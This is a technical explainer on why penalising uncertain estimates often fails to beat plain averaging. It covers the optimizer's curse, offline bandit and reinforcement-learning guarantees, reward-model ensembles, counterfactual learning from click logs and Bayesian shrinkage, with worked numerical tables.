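# Why pessimism about uncertain estimates often fails to beat averaging

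## What is the difference between penalising uncertainty and averaging?

In statistics and machine learning, pessimism means scoring an option below its average estimate, and further below when the estimate is more uncertain. Averaging scores the option by the mean of the available estimates, with no penalty for uncertainty. Either method can be used to choose from limited data, whether the options are drugs tested on a few dozen patients each or thousands of candidate answers from a chatbot. In many experiments pessimism adds little to a plain average, and in some it does harm, even though it has respectable theory behind it and fits the common intuition that an untested option deserves some suspicion.

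### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is unbiased with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the chosen option disappoints on average even when every estimate is unbiased. Their remedy was to adjust the estimates with a prior. Among equally good options, picking the highest score means picking the largest error, as Arbuzov (2026) notes in *Decision System Engineering*, and that error grows with the number of candidates. With ten options, the average overestimate is about 1.54.

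Reinforcement learning researchers call this maximisation bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that if m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate exceeds their true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

Overestimating the winner and picking the wrong option are different mistakes, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats them as separate targets that call for different corrections. The second mistake is usually measured as regret, the value lost by not taking the best option. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options. When the options are equally good, the overestimate is largest, at 0.85, but regret is zero because no option is better than the one chosen. When their true values lie one standard deviation apart, the overestimate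 falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. In each case, subtracting the same amount from every score would remove the overestimate without changing the choice, because a penalty affects the choice only if it is larger for some options than for others.

Sometimes the overestimate itself causes the wrong choice. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview, gives a small example. One action ends the task with a reward of 0. The other leads to a second stage with many possible actions, each worth −0.1 on average but with noisy rewards. The highest of the many estimates may well be positive, which would lead a system that relies on it to choose the worse action.

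### Bandits, logged data and reward models

A bandit is a problem of choosing one of several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In the offline version, the chooser has only a log of past pulls. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes an almost ideal log that can still lead to the wrong choice. Arm 1 has an average reward of 1 and arm 2 has an average reward of 0, both with noise of standard deviation 1, and all but one of the pulls are of arm 1. The single pull of arm 2 gives a reward above 1 about one time in six, so choosing the arm with the highest average in the log picks the wrong arm about that often, however many pulls of arm 1 the log holds.

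Their remedy is to subtract a penalty of √(2 log(4A/δ)/N), where A is the number of arms, N is the number of times the given arm was pulled, and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 3.2 for an arm with one pull and 0.1 for an arm with a thousand, which nearly rules out the poorly sampled arm.

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) extends this to sequences of decisions. The system learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) from a fixed dataset, with no new trials. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, justify that restriction with the examples of clinical trials and online education, where a half-trained algorithm that experiments on real people can hurt them. Much then depends on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the actions that a good policy would take. The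 dataset need not represent every possible action because, as Chen and colleagues point out, finding one good policy does not require evaluating all the bad ones accurately.

The problem takes another form in language models. Developers train a reward model on preference data, typically people's choices between pairs of answers, and use it to score another model's outputs. The simplest use is best-of-n sampling: the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses values of n up to 12,500, and the optimizer's curse can be strong when selecting from so many answers. Developers can also train the language model itself to get high scores. Past some point, true quality falls as the reward model's score rises, which is called overoptimisation. A common way to limit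 it is a KL penalty, which reduces the training reward as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference policy, usually the model before this training.

### Measuring what a model does not know

In a bandit, the number of times an arm was pulled shows how well the log covers it. A reward model is almost never given the same answer twice, so counts can't measure coverage. The usual substitute is an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task but differing in random seed, data sample or pretraining. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to measure uncertainty in reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data and varied only the seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The spread of an ensemble is how much its members' scores differ on one input, measured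 as a standard deviation or a variance.

Pessimism is normally meant to penalise epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes or labels themselves, and *JUCAL* (2026) gives label noise and overlapping classes as sources of it. If people differ over which of two jokes is funnier, a thousand more ratings will give a precise estimate of the share who prefer each joke, but they will not make the next rating predictable. Someone who cares only about average reward has no reason to penalise an option for this randomness.

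The distinction is less clean than the definitions suggest. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the question concerns another region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. More examples from the first region never help, while a single example from the second reveals the bit. Whether more data helps therefore depends on whether it covers the region in question.

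Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the terminology, describes a case where only two candidate models remain and they confidently contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is measured by disagreement, but close to zero if it is measured by how many plausible models are left. Ensemble spread measures disagreement, and experiments are needed to determine whether it follows actual error.

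### The scoring rules

Let k models give one option the scores r₁, …, rₖ, with mean m and standard deviation s. Four rules for turning these into a single score recur throughout the literature:

- Mean: m
- Lower confidence bound (LCB): m − λs
- Variance penalty: m − λs²
- Minimum over members: the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ

The multiplier λ is the penalty weight, and setting it to zero gives the mean. The size of λ is only meaningful for a particular formula. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the LCB's ranking unchanged at the same λ, but the variance penalty then needs a λ ten times smaller to keep its ranking. The term "confidence bound" also fits a bandit better than an ensemble. In the bandit example, theory sets the penalty so that the true value lies above the bound with a known probability. Subtracting a multiple of ensemble spread doesn't guarantee this unless the spread is calibrated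 to the error.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the rules through one expression, −β log(average of e^(−r/β)). It gives the average score after an opponent has shifted probability towards the low scores, subject to a penalty for shifting that is scaled by β. The result approaches the mean as β grows, because the penalty discourages any shift, and approaches the minimum as β goes to zero, because all the weight moves to the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expression is exactly the mean minus s²/(2β), which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

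With only two models, the minimum and the LCB coincide. Call the scores a and b. Their mean is (a + b)/2, and each lies |a − b|/2 away from it. The population standard deviation, which divides the squared deviations by the number of scores, is therefore also |a − b|/2. Subtracting it from the mean leads straight to the lower score:

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2 = m − s

The minimum of two estimates is a lower confidence bound with penalty weight λ = 1. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) use this identity in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* to interpret TD3 and SAC, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms that take the lower of two value estimates. Both are pessimistic, even though neither has an explicit penalty weight.

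With more than two members, the minimum is no longer the mean minus a fixed multiple of the spread, and it tends to become more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. For independent, normally distributed errors, it lies on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true mean with two members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the expected population standard deviation also depends on the number of members, so the same λ gives a slightly different LCB penalty in a larger ensemble.

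### Five models and two options

Suppose five models score option A 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and option B 9, 8, 7, 7, 4. B has a mean of 7, a population variance of 2.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.67. A's scores are identical, so a penalty for uncertainty leaves its mean at 6.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7 | B |
| LCB, λ = 0.5 | 6 | 6.16 | B |
| LCB, λ = 1 | 6 | 5.33 | A |
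| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 6 | 5.6 | A |
| Minimum | 6 | 4 | A |

The LCB switches from B to A once λ exceeds 1/1.67, or about 0.6, and the variance penalty switches at about 0.36. These thresholds depend on how the variance is calculated. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by k, as above, whereas Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1, which raises the variance of B to 3.5 and lowers the thresholds to about 0.53 and 0.29.

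A bigger worry is that five scores give a poor estimate of variance. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the estimate at about 71% for an ensemble of five with normally distributed scores. They also warn that a variance penalty can push an option's score below the lowest score from any member. For B this happens once λ passes 1.07, and at λ = 1.5 it scores 2.8 although no model rated it below 4.

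### One model, an average, and an average with a penalty

One of these five models, picked at random, would choose B four times in five and might score it at 9. Averaging all five lowers that score to 7 without any penalty. A penalised ensemble both uses more models and subtracts a penalty, so beating a single model doesn't show that the penalty helped. In the best-of-n runs of Coste and colleagues without label noise, all the ensemble rules, including the plain mean, beat the single model by up to about 30%. To isolate the penalty's effect, an experiment has to compare a penalised score with the mean of the same ensemble members.

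Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, supply the algebra for what averaging does on its own. Split each model's error into a part c common to all the models and a part u of its own, independent from model to model. The error of the average then has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/k

Averaging five models cuts the variance from their individual errors to a fifth of what it would be in a single model. It doesn't reduce shared error, a mistake that all the models make in the same direction, and this error can outweigh the benefit of adding models. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

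Spread reflects only the individual part of the error. Once the models share a common scale, the expected variance across their estimates is Var(u) × (k − 1)/k, which does not depend on c. A penalty on spread therefore penalises the errors that averaging has already reduced and misses the ones that averaging leaves in place. If all five models overrated A by three points, A would still have a spread of zero, and none of the penalties in the table would lower its score.

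A penalty can still help in a narrower set of cases, when errors are larger for some options than for others, as with the arm that had a single pull. The highest average is then more likely to be high by luck. Marking down options with a wide spread can correct for this, but only if a wide spread goes with overestimation. B's five scores are not enough to tell whether it does. Switching from B to A, which is worth 6, loses one point if B is truly worth 7 and gains two if B is worth 4.

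## Do bandit theory and experiments favour pessimism?

A penalty for uncertainty is easiest to test in bandits, because pull counts measure the uncertainty directly. Theorists have proved a strong guarantee for the lower confidence bound (LCB), but they have also proved that a plain average does about as well in the worst case. Which result matters for a given log depends mostly on whether the log has plenty of data on a good arm.

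### A guarantee that depends on one good arm

Suppose every arm i has an average mᵢ and a margin bᵢ, and the margins are wide enough that each true mean μᵢ lies between mᵢ − bᵢ and mᵢ + bᵢ. The LCB rule picks the arm with the highest mᵢ − bᵢ. Jiang and Xie give a short proof that limits its regret:

1. The true mean of the chosen arm is at least as high as that arm's lower bound.
2. That lower bound is at least as high as the best arm's lower bound, or the rule would have picked the best arm.
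3. The best arm's lower bound is at most twice its margin below its true mean.

The regret is therefore at most twice the margin of the best arm, and the margins of the other arms do not affect this bound. The proof also works with any other arm in place of the best one, if the difference between their true means is added to the bound. The bound is then small as long as one nearly best arm has been sampled well.

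The greedy rule, which picks the arm with the highest average, has no such protection. That average may overestimate the arm by its full margin, so a guarantee has to allow for the widest margin in the log. In the earlier example, with a thousand pulls of an arm worth 1 and a single pull of an arm worth 0, the margins were about 0.1 and 3.2. The LCB rule's regret is at most 0.2. The same reasoning gives the greedy rule a limit of 3.3, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1, the difference between the two arms.

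*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) describes a bandit on which the greedy rule does badly even when the log is very large. Arm 1 always returns 0.99, and every other arm returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Arm 1 makes up about half the log, arm 2 a quarter, arm 3 an eighth, and so on. With A arms and a log of n pulls, for any n up to 2^A, some arm has an expected count of one or two. The log contains exactly one pull of that arm at least one time in ten, and half of those pulls return 1, which beats arm 1's 0.99. Over this whole range, the greedy rule's expected regret stays above 0.02, while the LCB rule's regret shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

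When we choose the option with the highest estimated value, one large overestimate may be enough to ruin the choice, while underestimating nearly every option can be harmless. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that regret is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option is not underestimated by much. The second is the largest overestimate of any option.

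### Policies instead of arms

In a task with many steps, the options are whole policies, and there are far more of them than any dataset can cover. Buckman and colleagues compare a naive algorithm, which treats the dataset as an accurate picture of the environment, with one that subtracts α times an uncertainty term, where α runs from 0 to 1. Write u(π) for the uncertainty about policy π. With high probability, the regret is at most

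min over π of [shortfall of π + (1 + α) u(π)] + (1 − α) × max over π of u(π)

At α = 0 this is the naive algorithm, and the last term is small only if uncertainty is low for every policy. At α = 1 the last term disappears, and one good policy with low uncertainty is enough. But the first term is larger than at α = 0, so the α with the best guarantee is generally between 0 and 1.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, reach a similar result for a specific algorithm, pessimistic value iteration. The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the task. At each step, it estimates the value of each action in each state and subtracts a penalty Γ. The penalty must exceed the estimation error for all states, actions and steps at once, with a chosen high probability. If it does, the regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's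 path.

This guarantee holds however poorly the data cover the environment and however the actions were chosen, as long as the data come from that environment. But it is of little use if the data miss the optimal path, because the penalties along that path are then large. For linear environments, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues show that regret falls as 1/√K when the data cover the optimal policy well, with K the number of recorded trajectories. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this worst case by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task.

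They attribute the greedy rule's trouble to a "spurious correlation" between the policy and the errors in the data. This is the optimizer's curse applied to whole policies. The optimal policy is not affected because it does not depend on the data. A valid penalty removes this part of the regret and leaves only the part due to uncertainty about the optimal policy.

Buckman and colleagues tested their predictions on a small gridworld, with 2,000 recorded transitions, and on four simplified Atari games, with 500,000 each. They varied the policy that collected the data from near-optimal to random. In the games, the naive algorithm did well on fully exploratory data and poorly on data from a near-optimal policy. The pessimistic algorithm copied a near-optimal policy successfully and improved on it somewhat when the data were more varied. In Freeway, however, pessimism barely improved on copying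 the data, while the naive algorithm was nearly optimal at intermediate levels of randomness.

The games are a weaker test of uncertainty penalties than the gridworld. Buckman and colleagues considered no uncertainty estimate for neural networks good enough to use, and the practical alternative they describe penalises a policy for differing from the one that collected the data. This penalty is cruder because it persists even when there is enough data to remove the uncertainty.

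### Optimism has the same worst case

A proof that pessimism is optimal sounds decisive, but optimality depends on how one weighs different problems against each other. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put pessimism, averaging and optimism into one family and compared them on equal terms. Each rule in the family picks the arm with the highest value of

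mᵢ + α/√nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of pulls of arm i. (This α carries a sign, unlike the one above.) A negative α gives the LCB rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an upper confidence bound (UCB), which raises the score of poorly sampled arms. Online algorithms use UCBs to explore. In an offline problem there is nothing left to explore, and favouring the arm one knows least about seems perverse.

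Yet all three have nearly the same worst case. Let k be the number of arms, n_min the count of the least-sampled arm, and β = √(2 log(k/δ)), where δ is a small failure probability that Xiao and colleagues tie to n_min. For noise of standard deviation 1 or less in the relevant technical sense, they prove that every α between −β and β keeps the regret below

12 √(log(k/δ)/n_min)

They also prove that, for any algorithm, some set of true means produces a regret of at least a constant times 1/√n_min. Every rule in the family is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor.

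The worst case for each rule involves the least-sampled arm. The UCB rule can choose a bad arm that looks promising because it has few pulls, while the LCB rule can pass over an excellent arm that has few pulls. If one arm has four pulls, a million pulls of each of the others won't fix the worst case, because we can't tell from the data whether that arm is slightly better or slightly worse than the rest.

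This does not contradict the guarantee for the LCB. That regret bound is small when the log covers the best arm well, but a worst-case analysis with fixed counts includes problems where the log covers the best arm poorly.

### No rule is best on every problem

A finer standard, often used for online bandits, does not separate the rules offline. It requires an algorithm to come close to the best achievable result on each individual problem, after excluding algorithms that do well on one problem only by ignoring the data. Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm meets it.

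The proof uses two problems with two arms each. Arm 1 is better in the first, and arm 2 is better by the same amount in the second. A rule that leans towards arm 1 does very well on the first problem and worse on the second, and a rule that leans towards arm 2 does the reverse. Choosing the arm with the higher plain average gives the smallest possible worst-case regret over the pair. But a rule that leans towards the better arm has lower regret on that problem, by a factor that grows exponentially with √n_min.

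Xiao and colleagues describe the resulting regret as "arbitrarily larger" than the optimum. This is true of the ratio, but the absolute regret in this construction is small. The gap between the arms stays at half a point or more as the counts grow, so all the rules involved eventually pick the right arm almost every time. The theorem rules out a universally best rule, but it doesn't show that leaning the wrong way, towards optimism or pessimism, adds much regret on large datasets.

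One standard does favour pessimism. Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's regret by a measure of the problem's difficulty, which is the expected error of a good estimate of the best arm's mean when the analyst is told which arm is best. For the LCB rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times √(log n), where n is the total number of pulls. For the greedy and UCB rules, the ratio grows without limit on some sequences of logs, even after allowing for that logarithmic factor.

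This criterion allows a rule little regret when the best arm is well sampled and much more when it is not. That matches the LCB's performance, which is good in the first case and bad in the second. Someone who expects the log to favour good arms has much more reason to adopt the criterion than someone who does not. Xiao and colleagues themselves use it to characterise when pessimism is beneficial, which is when the data are informative about the value of the optimal choice.

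### Which logs made each rule win

Xiao and colleagues also simulated the three rules on a bandit with 100 arms. The best arm had a mean of 1, each following arm was worth about 0.01 less, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. They ran each rule 500 times on four kinds of log:

| Logging policy | Rule with the lowest regret |
|---|---|
| Best arm gets 30% of pulls, the rest share the remainder equally | LCB |
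| Tenth-best arm gets 30% of pulls, the rest share the remainder equally | LCB |
| Best arm pulled very rarely, the rest equally often | UCB |
| Ten best arms pulled very rarely, the rest equally often | UCB |

The second row illustrates the comparator argument from the LCB's guarantee. The favoured arm has a mean of 0.91, so choosing it gives up only 0.09. Choosing among the 99 others risked a larger loss, because one of them could have a high average by luck. In the bottom rows, the log has little data on the best arms, which is nearly the opposite of what a competent logging policy would produce. The greedy rule did not win on any of the four.

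With two arms the result was more even. Xiao and colleagues gave one arm 10 pulls and the other 5, then 100 and 10, and varied the difference in true means from −1 to 1. The LCB rule was best on the half of these problems where the better arm had more pulls, and the UCB rule was best on the other half. When the difference was large, all the rules did well.

As the number of arms grows, the LCB is the better choice more often. Suppose a log samples a random half of ten arms very well and the others hardly at all. There are 252 ways to choose the five well-sampled arms. The LCB needs only one good arm among them, but the UCB's guarantee can match the LCB's only if they are exactly the five worst. The LCB therefore has the better guarantee in at least 251 of the 252 cases. In simulations that measured actual regret, with a random half or quarter of the arms well sampled, the share of problems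 on which the LCB was best also quickly approached 100% as arms were added.

This is the best general evidence for pessimism in bandits, because it doesn't assume that the logging policy was good. But it does assume a sharp divide between well-sampled and neglected arms. When all arms have equal counts, the three rules always make the same choice. The simulation also measures only how often the LCB came first, so it shows how common the advantage is but not how large it is.

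### An arm with 100 trials and an arm with 4

Suppose arm A has averaged 0.60 over 100 trials and arm B has averaged 0.65 over 4. The noise in a single trial is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error is 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B. The LCB rule subtracts one standard error from each average, and the UCB rule adds one.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
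|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| LCB | 0.55 | 0.40 | A |
| UCB | 0.65 | 0.90 | B |

The LCB rule switches to A once it subtracts more than a quarter of a standard error. The penalties derived from theory are much larger. With δ = 0.05 and the noise scaled to 0.5, the formula for β gives a penalty of 0.14 for A and 0.68 for B, so the rule would choose B only if B averaged more than 1.14 over its four trials.

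B is the right choice if its true mean is higher than A's. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is 0.50 to 0.70 for A and 0.15 to 1.15 for B, so either rule could turn out to be right. If A's true mean is 0.60, choosing A loses 0.20 when B's is 0.80, and choosing B loses 0.20 when B's is 0.40.

One pair of averages can't show how a rule performs in general, because other samples from the same arms could give different averages. The next table gives the expected regret over all possible samples when A's true value is 0.60 and the trial counts are the same.

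| True mean of B | Greedy | LCB | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.043 | 0.100 | 0.012 |
| 0.40 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0.100 |

The LCB rule does best when the neglected arm is bad and worst when it is good, and the UCB rule does the reverse. The greedy rule is never the best, but its worst-case regret is the smallest. If the two values of B were equally likely, it would also have the lowest average regret, at 0.043 compared with 0.056 for each of the others. Pessimism helps in this example only if B is more likely to be bad than good. A chooser who knows how such arms usually perform can include that knowledge in the estimates, without a penalty.

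Even someone who cares only about the worst case need not pick A. Jiang and Xie distinguish between maximising the worst-case return, as the LCB does, and keeping the worst-case regret low. Using the two-standard-error ranges, choosing A could forgo up to 1.15 − 0.50 = 0.65, while choosing B could forgo up to 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, so B is the cautious choice by the regret measure. With two arms and symmetric ranges, the arm with the higher average always has the lower worst-case regret. Choosing at random, with a probability of about 46% of picking A, lowers the largest expected regret further, to 0.30.

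Buckman and colleagues dispute the suggestion that good and bad surprises are equally likely. They argue that most real tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and very few good ones. A dataset leaves the value of most policies uncertain, so the policy whose value is most overestimated will probably be a bad one. This is plausible for long tasks, where a random sequence of actions rarely achieves anything. It is less obviously true of two treatments or ten headlines that somebody thought worth trying.

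### Penalties in learning from clicks

Websites hold huge logs of this kind. A news site records which article it showed, whether the reader clicked, and how likely its system was to show that article. The log does not show whether the reader would have clicked on a different article. Analysts can reweight the log to estimate how a new policy would have performed. If the old system showed an article with probability 0.01 and the new one would show it with probability 0.5, each recorded click on it counts fifty times. The estimate is unbiased if the old system had some chance of showing every relevant article, but a handful of heavily weighted records can dominate it.

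Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, add a penalty for this. Let R̂ be the reweighted average loss of a policy, with very large weights cut off at a maximum, and let V be the variance of the reweighted losses over n records. Their method, called POEM, looks for the policy that minimises

R̂ + λ√(V/n)

Lower loss is better, so adding the penalty makes the estimate pessimistic. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary reweighted estimate. The penalty is small for policies close to the old system, whose weights are near 1, and large for policies that favour rarely shown options. This method measures the uncertainty of a whole policy from the log itself, without an ensemble.

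Theory also gives a reason to penalise variance. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) points out that when the variance is small enough, the main term in the error bound shrinks as 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. A variance penalty therefore steers learning towards low-variance policies, whose performance can be estimated most precisely from the logged data.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested the method on four classification datasets whose items can each have several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the data, let it guess labels, and recorded only how many of its guesses were wrong. The learners had to improve on that policy using this record. The table shows the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs, for batch optimisation, which uses the whole dataset at each step, and stochastic optimisation, which uses small random samples.

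| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Batch, no penalty | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| Batch, with penalty | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Stochastic, no penalty | 1.519 | 4.614 | 3.023 | 1.118 |
| Stochastic, with penalty | 1.143 | 4.517 | 2.522 | 0.996 |

The penalty helped in all eight comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test. With batch optimisation, the penalty cut errors by 22% on TMC, but by only 3% on Yeast, 2% on Scene and 0.3% on LYRL. The LYRL reduction, from 0.921 to 0.918, would be hard to notice in use.

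The penalty's gains look larger with stochastic optimisation, at 25% on Scene and 11% on LYRL, but much of this seems to come from a weak baseline. On Scene, the unpenalised stochastic learner scored 1.519, barely better than the logging policy, while the unpenalised batch learner scored 1.193. Changing the optimiser therefore gave most of the improvement that adding the penalty had given. On LYRL, the batch learner without a penalty even beat the stochastic learner with one. The strongest case for the penalty is TMC, where it made a large difference with both optimisers.

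The penalty also adds computing time. One batch training run on LYRL took 561 seconds with it and 21 without. The thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that computing the variance term requires a pass over the entire dataset, which scales badly. Swaminathan and Joachims cut the LYRL run to 120 seconds with an approximation that suits stochastic optimisation. Wu and Wang later proposed estimating the penalty from random samples of the log.

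Too heavy a penalty can make the method choose a policy that avoids the logged data entirely. The method rescales losses to lie between −1 and 0, so a policy that never takes any of the logged actions has an estimated loss of exactly 0, the worst possible, and a variance of 0. The variance is 0 here because there are no relevant data, although conclusive data can also give a variance of 0. The policies the log does cover all have some variance, so a large enough λ pushes their scores above 0 and leaves the policy that avoids the data with the best score. Swaminathan and Joachims warn against setting λ this high and suggest a ceiling at which the logging policy itself still scores below 0.

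### Pessimistic models of what users will click

Recommender systems can also predict the reward directly, by training a model to estimate how likely a user is to click on an item. *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* (Jeunen and Goethals, 2022) starts from the problem that a recommender skews its own training data. If the old system rarely showed an item, the model has little data on it and may greatly overestimate how likely a user is to click on it.

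Their remedy is to recommend the item with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB), calculated from a Bayesian model's predicted reward and uncertainty for each item. The survey *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) describes how Jeunen and Goethals compared this rule with policies that use only the point estimates, on datasets generated under a range of conditions. This comparison isolates the effect of penalising uncertainty. However, the LCB needs a penalty weight, and the survey notes that the best value may not be easy to find.

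Ranking makes the choice harder because the options are whole lists of items, and a log can cover only a small fraction of them. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) applies lower confidence bounds to the estimated value of each list. The paper argues that these bounds can bring major benefits when the log contains the good items, because their bounds are then tight, but that they may not be useful if the estimates are poor everywhere. If no good item is measured well, the highest lower bound may belong to a mediocre item that the old system showed often.

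## Why can a good average need no penalty?

When an estimate already reflects how options with little testing usually turn out, decision theory gives no reason to subtract anything more. But this argument applies only to a particular kind of average, and most systems compute a different one.

### Choosing the highest posterior mean

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. Updating it on the data gives the posterior. An arm's posterior mean is its expected reward given everything the chooser knows.

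*Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) proves that picking the arm with the highest posterior mean gives the highest expected reward. Given a particular log, each arm's expected reward is its posterior mean, so no other arm or random mixture of arms can beat the one with the highest mean. This is true of every possible log, so it is also true on average over logs.

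Adding a penalty to the posterior mean either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it to an arm with a lower posterior mean. Suppose one arm has a posterior mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.09, and another has 0.58 and 0.04. Subtracting one standard deviation gives the first arm 0.51 and the second 0.54, so the penalty switches the choice to the second arm and lowers the expected reward by 0.02. The mean of 0.60 already accounts for the chance that the first arm is worse than it looks, as well as the chance that it is better.

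Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, tested the theorem on simulated problems drawn from the same prior the method used. The greedy rule did better on average than a rule that subtracted a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. This confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence about real logs, where the analyst doesn't know the true prior. The penalty was also heavy. Its formula gives a weight of about 5.2 for ten features and a failure probability of 5%.

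### How shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse

If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are symmetric, the highest estimate will be too high seven times in eight, because it is too low only when all three are. This is the optimizer's curse. Bidders in auctions face a version of it called the winner's curse. Arbuzov cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

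Suppose the true values of three options come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds independent noise of the same size. On average, the highest estimate is 1.20, but the option it belongs to is worth only 0.60. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy corrects this by halving every estimate, which lowers the winner's average score to 0.60 and removes the expected disappointment.

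A posterior mean needs no penalty because it already takes account of all the data. The chooser uses those same data to pick an option, so learning which one was picked adds no information about its value.

The same fact explains why the greedy rule can do without a penalty. Its regret is the sum of three parts:

1. the best option's true value minus its estimate
2. the best option's estimate minus the chosen option's estimate
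3. the chosen option's estimate minus its true value

The second part is never positive, because the rule picks the highest estimate. The third is the optimizer's curse, and with a correct posterior it averages zero. Only the error about the best option remains. Aouali and colleagues use this to bound the greedy rule's average regret by a multiple of the posterior uncertainty about the best option. The LCB rule's guarantee had the same form but applied to each problem separately, while this bound applies to the average over problems drawn from the prior.

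Halving all three estimates corrected the winner's estimated value without changing which option won. When every option has the same amount of data and the same prior, shrinkage keeps their order, so choosing by raw averages works just as well. *Valuing Winners* similarly reports that, in simulated experiments, uncorrected averages were best for keeping regret low whenever the treatments differed, even where other methods gave a less biased estimate of the winner's value. Shrinkage can change which option wins when some options have much less data than others.

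### The formula for normal data

Suppose an arm's true mean μ has a normal prior with standard deviation τ, and its sample mean has a normal error with standard error s. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the data gives another normal distribution, which peaks where the following sum is smallest:

(μ − prior mean)²/τ² + (sample mean − μ)²/s²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(μ − prior mean)/τ² = (sample mean − μ)/s²

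The peak of a normal distribution is also its mean, so solving for μ gives

posterior mean = prior mean + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (sample mean − prior mean)

The fraction is the weight on the data. It approaches 1 when the arm has many trials, and 0 when it has few.

The two arms from the bandit example have a prior mean of 0.5, with τ = 0.1 and reward noise of 0.5 as before.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
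| Trials | 100 | 4 |
| Sample mean | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Standard error | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the data | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Posterior mean | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.045 | 0.093 |

B had the higher raw average, but A has the higher posterior mean, even without a penalty. This prior carries as much weight as 25 trials with an average of 0.5, far more than B's four trials. B would need an average above 1.08 over its four trials to overtake A, which is close to the 1.14 that the LCB rule required with its theoretical penalties.

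Shrinkage resembles pessimism here because both arms averaged above the prior mean. It lowers B's average by 0.13 and A's by only 0.02. But if B had averaged 0.35, shrinkage would have raised its score by 0.13, while a lower confidence bound (LCB) would still have lowered it.

Arms that look good are usually the ones in contention, so the resemblance is common in practice. Arbuzov notes that a fixed cutoff on raw scores admits too many members of a noisier group, and that the ones it admits are worse. With the prior above and a cutoff of 0.65, about 29% of arms with four trials would pass, compared with 9% of arms with a hundred. The true means of the four-trial arms that passed would average 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the hundred-trial arms. If the cutoff applied to posterior means instead, the four-trial arms would almost never pass.

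### When the known arms are all bad

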